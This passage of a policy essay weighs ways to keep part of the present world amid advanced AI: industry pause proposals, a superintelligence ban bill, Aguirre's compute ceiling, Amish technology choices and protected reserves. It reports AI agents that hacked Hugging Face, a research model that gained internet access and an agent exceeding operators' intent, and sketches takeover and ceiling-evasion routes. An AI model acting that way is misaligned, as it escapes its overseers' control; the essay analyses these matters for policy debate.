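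Both countries would also give up a great deal of money. Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, describes its potential market as worth $30 trillion (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*), roughly what the American economy produces in a year. Companies tend to be optimistic when selling shares, but governments have similar hopes. A House of Commons committee calculated that AI could make Britain's economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*). The same committee wants a regulator with the power to pause high-risk training, so the prospect of growth doesn't rule out restraint. But it argues for safeguards partly on the grounds that people won't adopt AI they don't trust.

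### What the companies have offered

The companies' leaders now ask for more restraint than the American president does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up the development of better AI, and because the agents in the Hugging Face incident sacrificed themselves for their group's success. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

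Amodei proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic has promised to do even if its rivals do not. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some of that would need government help, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

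But Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and hopes AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Yeni Safak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that Altman agreed with him and promised evaluators similar access, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed in the right direction. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is another competitor, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. In that case the most powerful systems would still exist, but only their owners would have them.

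Karpf objects that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow, and that the industry shouldn't regulate itself. A leading company could indeed gain from rules that hold everyone to a similar pace. That is a reason for someone else to write the rules, but it doesn't make the danger less real. The companies' earlier promises are a better reason for doubt. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and Bernie Sanders's Senate office says none took meaningful steps to keep its word.

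OpenAI has stopped twice. Its August pause, after the Hugging Face incident, lasted about two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to its own *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A leading company can therefore stop its most important work at short notice and survive. But a rival can't gain much in two weeks, and OpenAI resumed once it had tightened its controls. The pauses show that companies will stop to fix a problem. They are little evidence that a company would stop for long enough to fall behind its rivals, and even less that it would give up its main aim.

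### Reasons other than the advocate's

Almost everyone calling for restraint talks about safety or speed. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI researcher who supports the Sanders–Casar bill, told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called a ban a good thing "for the foreseeable future". The former British minister Darren Jones wants a treaty for the "safe development of superintelligence" and says he doesn't mean a ban on innovation, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

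The Sanders–Casar bill would do more to preserve the status quo than its sponsors' arguments call for. It bans AI above a certain level of ability, with no exception for safe AI, so it would still apply after the danger had passed, though its supporters might then want to repeal it. There are also hints of motives besides safety. On 15 September Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference mentioned in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Bannon was there too. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote in November that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI. But he wants a different AI future, one that gives people more autonomy, and Meta is still trying to build it.

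The clearest refusals in 2026 were local. Landes reports that American communities voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres in the midterms and passed about 33 that restricted them. Most voters were worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services, and Landes warns against treating their votes as opposition to AI research. Still, a voter who opposes a data centre because she likes her town as it is has a reason much closer to Cohen's than any in the congressional debate, though her vote may only send the data centre to another town.

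### Waiting for a disaster

Many people expect governments to act only after something terrible happens. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American policy institute, told VOA that military AI will keep making fatal mistakes "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He would rather governments acted before then.

Disasters sometimes change policy quickly. In 1962 a bill to regulate American drug companies had been making little progress in Congress when the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Congress passed a version within months. Germany extended the lives of its nuclear reactors in 2010, then decided to close them all in 2011 after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. Campaigners therefore have reason to keep a bill ready. If a serious AI accident happened in 2027, Congress would be more likely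 to pass something like the Sanders–Casar bill because it already exists.

But governments often respond by managing a danger rather than ending it. China stopped approving new reactors after Fukushima and resumed the next year. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the world close to nuclear war. Within a year Washington and Moscow had a hotline, the model for the new AI channel, and a treaty against testing nuclear weapons above ground. Both kept testing underground, and the world's stock of warheads roughly doubled before it peaked in the 1980s. Sanders hopes that Trump and Xi will do what Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did, but the treaty Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 abolished one class of missiles and left both countries with thousands of other nuclear weapons.

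The response in the summer of 2026 was similar. The Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and led to bills, essays and a channel for reporting future incidents. Britain's AI minister told Parliament that the government's AI Security Institute had also reported an incident in which an agent went beyond what its operators intended (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). By 30 November Burnham was warning that AI had reached a "tipping point" (Associated Press (2026), *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*). He wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out these principles but doesn't propose a ban. The target date is November 2027, more than a year after Amodei published his warning about the following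 six to 12 months.

A disaster could also make governments less willing to stop. If the public blamed an AI attack on China, American leaders might want stronger AI to defend against the next one. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that governments accept greater economic costs once they see a technology as a security threat. That seems right, but Trump already treats AI as a matter of national security, and he concludes that America must win.

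A disaster would help only if it were bad enough to frighten both governments, small enough to recover from, and early enough to leave time to act. Nobody can arrange that, and people would have died to prompt a decision that governments could have made without a disaster. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the first disaster large enough to persuade everyone may leave nobody alive to respond. If people lose their influence gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, there may be no single event to react to. A status quo advocate most objects to a future in which everything works, and that future would include no disaster to prompt governments to stop.

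Governments can set a limit before scientists are able to reach it. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, a peer recalled the British committee that proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos (Parallel Parliament, 2026). When Parliament made the limit law in 1990, scientists couldn't keep embryos alive in a laboratory for nearly that long, so hardly anyone had to give up existing work. Laboratories came close to the limit in 2016, and in 2024 Britain's fertility regulator recommended extending it to 28 days.

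## Keeping part of the present world

If governments let AI development continue, a status quo advocate may still be able to save part of what she values. Governments might forbid the most capable kinds of AI. People who want the older way of life might get a place of their own while everyone else goes ahead with AI. Or developers might build AI that upholds existing customs and institutions.

### A ceiling with tools beneath it

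Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, defines his ceiling by three properties. A system has strong *autonomy* if it can carry out long tasks with little human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong *generality* if it can do many kinds of work that nobody specifically trained it for. It has strong *intelligence* if it matches human experts at what it does best. A driverless car is autonomous, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is intelligent, but neither is general. He thinks the combination of all three would let machines replace people wholesale, so his rules get stricter as a system gains more of them.

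| System | What the developer would have to do |
| --- | --- |
| Weak in all three | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing before training; before release, whatever the particular use calls for |
| Strong in two | Register the training; before release, show that the risk of major harm is low and pass independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Get a safety plan approved before training; before release, guarantee a limit on the risk and include an off-switch that nobody can remove |
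| Any system above the compute caps | Stop, until countries agree to raise the caps |

AGI would therefore be legal in principle, but only with a guarantee that no company can now give. Developers would also be liable for any harm such a system did, even if they weren't at fault, and Aguirre hopes this would deter them from building one. AI with one or two of the properties, which he calls *Tool AI*, could keep improving.

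The caps are 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP a second for running one. The second is very roughly the output of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. No model had reached the training cap when he proposed it in March 2025. The largest run known to Epoch AI had used about half as much, but frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, a rate that would close the gap in five months. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, estimates that one 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to train. Leading systems now also work as agents, so many of them probably have all three properties. Enforcing this ceiling today would mean withdrawing products that people use.

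A more basic difficulty is that the properties are hard to keep separate. Aguirre concedes in a note that a very general and capable system may be hard to build without making it easy to turn into an autonomous one. People can also join limited systems together. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) give the example of a financial report that no single agent could write. One agent divides up the work, another searches for news, another extracts figures from company filings, another analyses them, and the agent in charge writes the summary. Tomašev and his co-authors think AGI might first appear as a large network of this kind. This could happen suddenly, when somebody introduces a better program for assigning tasks, and people might not notice at once. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) makes the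 related point that an operator could bring this about just by improving how the agents communicate, so tests of each agent alone would miss it.

Coordination is still difficult for AI agents. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers found agents trained together easily slip into working separately instead of dividing the labour. But the agents that hacked Hugging Face coordinated well enough to do damage.

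Aguirre's method of counting compute partly addresses this. The total for any output includes every AI system that contributed to it, so joined agents share one limit. But that limit is generous. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has estimated that 10^15 FLOP a second is probably enough to match a human brain, and the cap would allow 100,000 times that. The count also goes back only to the last point where a person made a significant change, so a company could keep its totals down by having people edit the work at intervals. Tomašev and colleagues describe networks that hire people for narrow jobs while the agents set the aims. A good rule would have to take into account who sets the aims, which is much harder to inspect than the number of chips.

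Even a ceiling on AI that held would preserve less of the present world than an advocate might hope. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre says huge job losses are probable even without AGI, and he recommends a basic income and more respect for work that machines can't easily do. An advocate who wants to keep a world where people need one another's work needs a lower ceiling than his. Aguirre would also let humanity raise his ceiling one day, after a global discussion.

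### How the Amish choose

The Amish, a Christian group in North America known for travelling by horse and buggy, have kept an older way of life inside a modern country for generations. They numbered 421,200 in June 2026, according to the Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), and their population doubles about every 20 years. Families average five or more children, and at least 85% of them join the church as young adults.

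The Amish don't reject technology as such. As Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, each district, which has a few dozen households at most, reviews its rules twice a year, before communion. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote, and the burden of proof is on those who want change. Members care less about whether a device saves time than about what it does to the community. Peaceful Societies, a reference website, quotes a minister who described a church council meeting as an attempt to find out how inventions "will affect us as a people". Many Amish are allowed to ride in a car but not to own one, because someone who has to ask for a lift stays dependent on others. Their schools usually have little technology beyond a clock, a stove and a hand pump.

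These communities can also give up things they already use. Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones in the early 1900s, but disconnected them together in 1910 after gossip on the lines caused quarrels. Families then shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes. A century later, Nolt visited districts where members had exchanged their mobile phones for bulkier wireless ones without internet access. These examples can encourage advocates who want people to give up some of today's AI, although the Amish had substitutes in both cases.

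The Amish are only partly independent. The owner of an Amish firm told Michigan Public (2013) that he ran electric tools from solar panels and a diesel generator, and that an outside company managed his website. Ems (2014), in *Amish Workarounds*, found business owners in northern Indiana devising complicated ways to obey their church and still compete. The Amish live partly by selling to outsiders, and rely on them for hospitals and defence. If AI-run firms sold the same furniture for a tenth of the price, an Amish workshop would need customers who cared who had made it. The Amish would also be bidding for farmland against much richer buyers.

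A preserved version of 2010 would depend on outsiders even more. A few hundred families can maintain buggies and barns, but the smartphones, jet aircraft and hospital scanners of 2010 took suppliers in dozens of countries to make. The protected place would have to be enormous to make these things itself, or else import them from the AI economy it had declined to join.

### The price of leaving Earth alone

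A civilisation with superintelligence might be rich enough to leave the whole Earth to people who wanted to live as they do now. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of that reach the Earth. The Earth's share is

(1.7 × 10^17) / (3.8 × 10^26) ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

or about one part in two billion. If the civilisation also used the 10^20 stars in Bostrom's estimate, the share would be smaller by a further factor of 10^20.

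Preservation seems to require the smallest share of resources when measured by energy. The share is larger when measured by mass, because the Earth has about 0.2% of the mass of the Sun's planets and about half the mass of the four inner ones, which are mostly rock and metal. The AI economy would also start on Earth, where its factories would compete for the same land and water. Suppose a reserve reduces the economy's output by 1% at the beginning. After the economy has doubled ten times, a reserve of the same size reduces output by only about a thousandth of 1%. Its inhabitants are therefore in most danger early on, while their resources are still worth taking.

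Even if keeping part of the present world takes only a tiny share of resources, whoever controls them may not be willing to give it up. Yudkowsky has objected that rich people don't hand over small sums just because they wouldn't miss them. A tiny share can also be a large amount. If machines could run a mind on 20 watts, as a brain does, the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power about 8 × 10^15 minds, a million for every person alive. Someone who cares about the welfare of possible future people would regard forgoing those minds as a serious sacrifice.

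Still, a small motive would be enough, and compromise might supply one. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) doubt that people will ever fully agree about what is good. They think a very good future is more likely to come from partial agreement combined with trade. The *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* mentions two groups that might trade. One thinks a great future must stay recognisably human in its values, and the other thinks it must belong to something radically different. If the first group mostly wants the Earth and the second mostly wants as many stars as possible, each can have nearly everything it wants.

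A status quo advocate can accept such a deal if she wants the present world to exist *somewhere*, but not if she wants it to exist *everywhere*. A reserve could mostly satisfy Cohen's attachment to particular things, since it could keep All Souls and the David. It could not satisfy H.F., which requires humans to remain the dominant intelligent species for 10,000 years.

Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that threats and extortion could wipe out the gains from trade. People who love one irreplaceable planet would be easy to extort, because anyone able to damage it could demand concessions for leaving it alone.

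The other party to the bargain might be the machines. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider conscious AI systems that could get far more well-being out of the same resources than people can. If resources went wherever they did the most good, such minds would have a claim to nearly all of them. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* describes a compromise in which they get the vast majority and humans keep some. Suppose people alone would produce 1 unit of wealth, and people and digital minds together would produce 1,000. Humans with 1% of the total would have 10 units instead of 1. This would appeal to someone who wants to be richer, but an advocate of keeping the present world who was content with 1 unit would gain little, except perhaps that the digital minds would have a reason to keep the peace.

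### AI that keeps the rules

A few AI researchers with conservative views would rather use AI to protect existing institutions than keep it out. They think most plans for good AI aim at a world where everything adapts to what each person wants and nobody hears "no". In their view, people's values conflict, and living within limits and arguing over them is much of what gives life meaning. They want AGI to help communities maintain their norms and manage their disputes without settling everything for them.

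They compare the erosion of norms to a child bargaining with her parents. Each exception she wins becomes a precedent, so rules disappear one at a time and seldom return. Once most ten-year-olds have phones, a single family can hardly restore the old rule. An AI that took a community's rules seriously might help parents enforce them together, as many of the parents buying AI subscriptions seemed to want. These researchers would give AI public duties and limits rather than a goal to maximise, and would hand over authority slowly, in steps that people could reverse. *De-emphasise alignment, emphasise restraint* similarly proposes building AI without vast, open-ended goals, so that no single set of values takes over the future.

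Critics reply that competition would break the barriers. Suppose a town closes its shops on Sundays and its AI systems follow the rule. Firms elsewhere, whose AI works all week, take the town's business, and it has to abandon the rule or become poorer. Rules have always given way under this kind of pressure, and fast growth would make the pressure much stronger. The critics see three ways to avoid this: AGI comes much later, governments slow the transition until society can adjust, or one authority enforces the old barriers everywhere.

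The conservatives answer that they never said the barriers would survive on the present course, which they also think is bad. They are trying to describe a better aim before working out how to reach it. That is reasonable, but it doesn't give the advocate what she wants. Delay and a managed slowdown are forms of the halt she is trying to avoid. A single authority would concentrate power, and *Notes on dynamism, power, and virtue* argues that if people escape AI's catastrophes by massively concentrating power, they haven't succeeded.

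Someone would also have to decide which norms the AI should keep. A system built in Alabama in 1950 to uphold local institutions would have upheld segregation. An AI that allowed change whenever a community broadly agreed would protect people from outside pressure, but not from neighbours who might vote for the transformed world.

### Promises to people without power

In 1868 the United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux by treaty. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877. A century later the Supreme Court upheld compensation of more than $100 million, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land back. India, by contrast, forbids anyone to approach North Sentinel Island, whose few inhabitants drive strangers away, and the island has nothing that India badly wants.

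The Amish are safer than either group because they own land, can vote and sue, and make things that people buy. The inhabitants of a reserve beside an AI civilisation might have legal rights, but nobody outside might need anything from them. This is the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, confined to one territory. The inhabitants would do best to negotiate early, while companies and governments still want public support, and to have the promise to protect the reserve built into the AI systems as well as into law. That promise would be only as reliable as the systems' training, so people who refused AI because they distrusted it would still depend on it for their protection.

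A norm-keeping AI has the same weakness in a worse form, because the AI that protects people is also what they need protection from. If it misunderstood what they valued, they could correct it only if it let them. A ceiling is better in this respect because people still run the governments that enforce it, and they keep some leverage as long as AI tools leave them enough work to do.

### Children who want to leave

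Advocates who retreat to a reserve choose to live there, but their children don't. The Amish deal with this by baptising people only when they are old enough to decide. The Young Center explains that members promise obedience at baptism and may face excommunication if they break the promise, so those who leave before baptism break no vow. But they also need enough education to live elsewhere. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not make Amish parents keep their children in school beyond the eighth grade. Justice Douglas objected that nobody had asked most of the children, one of whom might want to be a pianist or an astronaut.

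Free exit also threatens the reserve's survival. If each couple has c children and a share r of them stay, each generation is r × c / 2 times the size of the last, leaving aside early deaths and newcomers. With five children and 85% staying, the ratio is about 2.1, which is why the Amish grow so fast. With two children and the same share staying, it is 0.85, and after ten generations a fifth of the population is left. A reserve that kept 85% of its young would need about 2.4 children per couple to keep its population steady, more than most rich countries had in 2010. If the outside world offered centuries of healthy life and half the young left, the reserve would need four children per couple.

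Newcomers probably wouldn't replace the people who leave. *Amish America's Study* reports that researchers counted only 154 outsiders who had joined the Amish in nearly a century, though the count missed some. Very large families aren't a lasting solution either, because at their present growth rate the Amish would outnumber today's world population in under 300 years. A reserve meant to last for H.F.'s 10,000 years would need births and departures to balance almost exactly, or else walls, which would make it a prison for anyone born there who wanted to leave.

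Under a worldwide ceiling, children have no place outside it to move to, but they can vote to raise it when they grow up. That right helps them only if they are in the majority. A young woman who wants the transformed world when most of her generation doesn't would be better off in a reserve she is free to leave.

### Medicine across the border

A ceiling, like any halt, delays treatments for everyone, including people who never agreed to wait. Aguirre accepts in *Engineering the future* that curing all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost", though he expects AI tools to speed up medicine a great deal.

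A reserve does much better, because the only adults who go without the benefits of powerful AI are those who stay. The difficulty is with children, who don't choose to live there. British and American courts already order blood transfusions for children whose parents refuse them on religious grounds. If doctors across the border could cure a child's leukaemia in an afternoon, it is hard to see why a reserve should be allowed to let her die. Treatment for ageing is less urgent, because she could decide whether to have it as an adult.

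Suppose a woman of 60 leaves for treatment and wants to come home with centuries left to live. If the reserve takes her back, and others like her, it will soon stop being a place where people live for about 100 years. If it turns her away, she has to choose between her life and everyone she knows. The Amish mostly avoid this dilemma because they use modern hospitals. Advocates of the reserve could likewise allow life-extending treatment. They would have to give up one of H.F.'s conditions, but this would remove the worst objection to the reserve.

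### Knowing that it is preserved

A village doctor in 2010 was needed because nobody could treat her patients better, but a doctor in a reserve would know that machines a few miles away could. She would also know that her patients were ill partly because the community had decided to keep things as they were. She might come to feel that she was acting out an old way of life rather than doing necessary work.

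The Amish know that cars exist, and their example suggests that this knowledge needn't spoil a life without them. A man who has to ask for a lift still needs his neighbour, even though the need comes from a rule they both accept. Nolt describes the Amish acceptance of limits as an expression of humility and part of following Jesus, so what they do has a purpose that better machines outside can't take away. An advocate of keeping the present world would need a conviction that gave its limits a similar purpose, and simply liking the world of 2010 may not be strong enough. The method also doesn't suit every kind of need. People can agree to build barns by hand so that they keep needing one another, but few would agree to die of curable cancers so that the village still needed its doctor.

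A ceiling largely avoids the problem, because nobody has the better machine. The doctor would know that people could have built one, but her patients would still need her. With a norm-keeping AI, people would still hold elections and run their town councils, but they would know that something much more capable was making sure nothing went badly wrong. Some would find that comforting, while others would feel that they were being looked after and no longer had real responsibility.

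Some activities, such as bringing up children and eating with friends, would hardly suffer under any of these arrangements. Research would suffer most in a reserve, where a physicist could spend 20 years on a problem knowing that anyone across the border could look up the answer.
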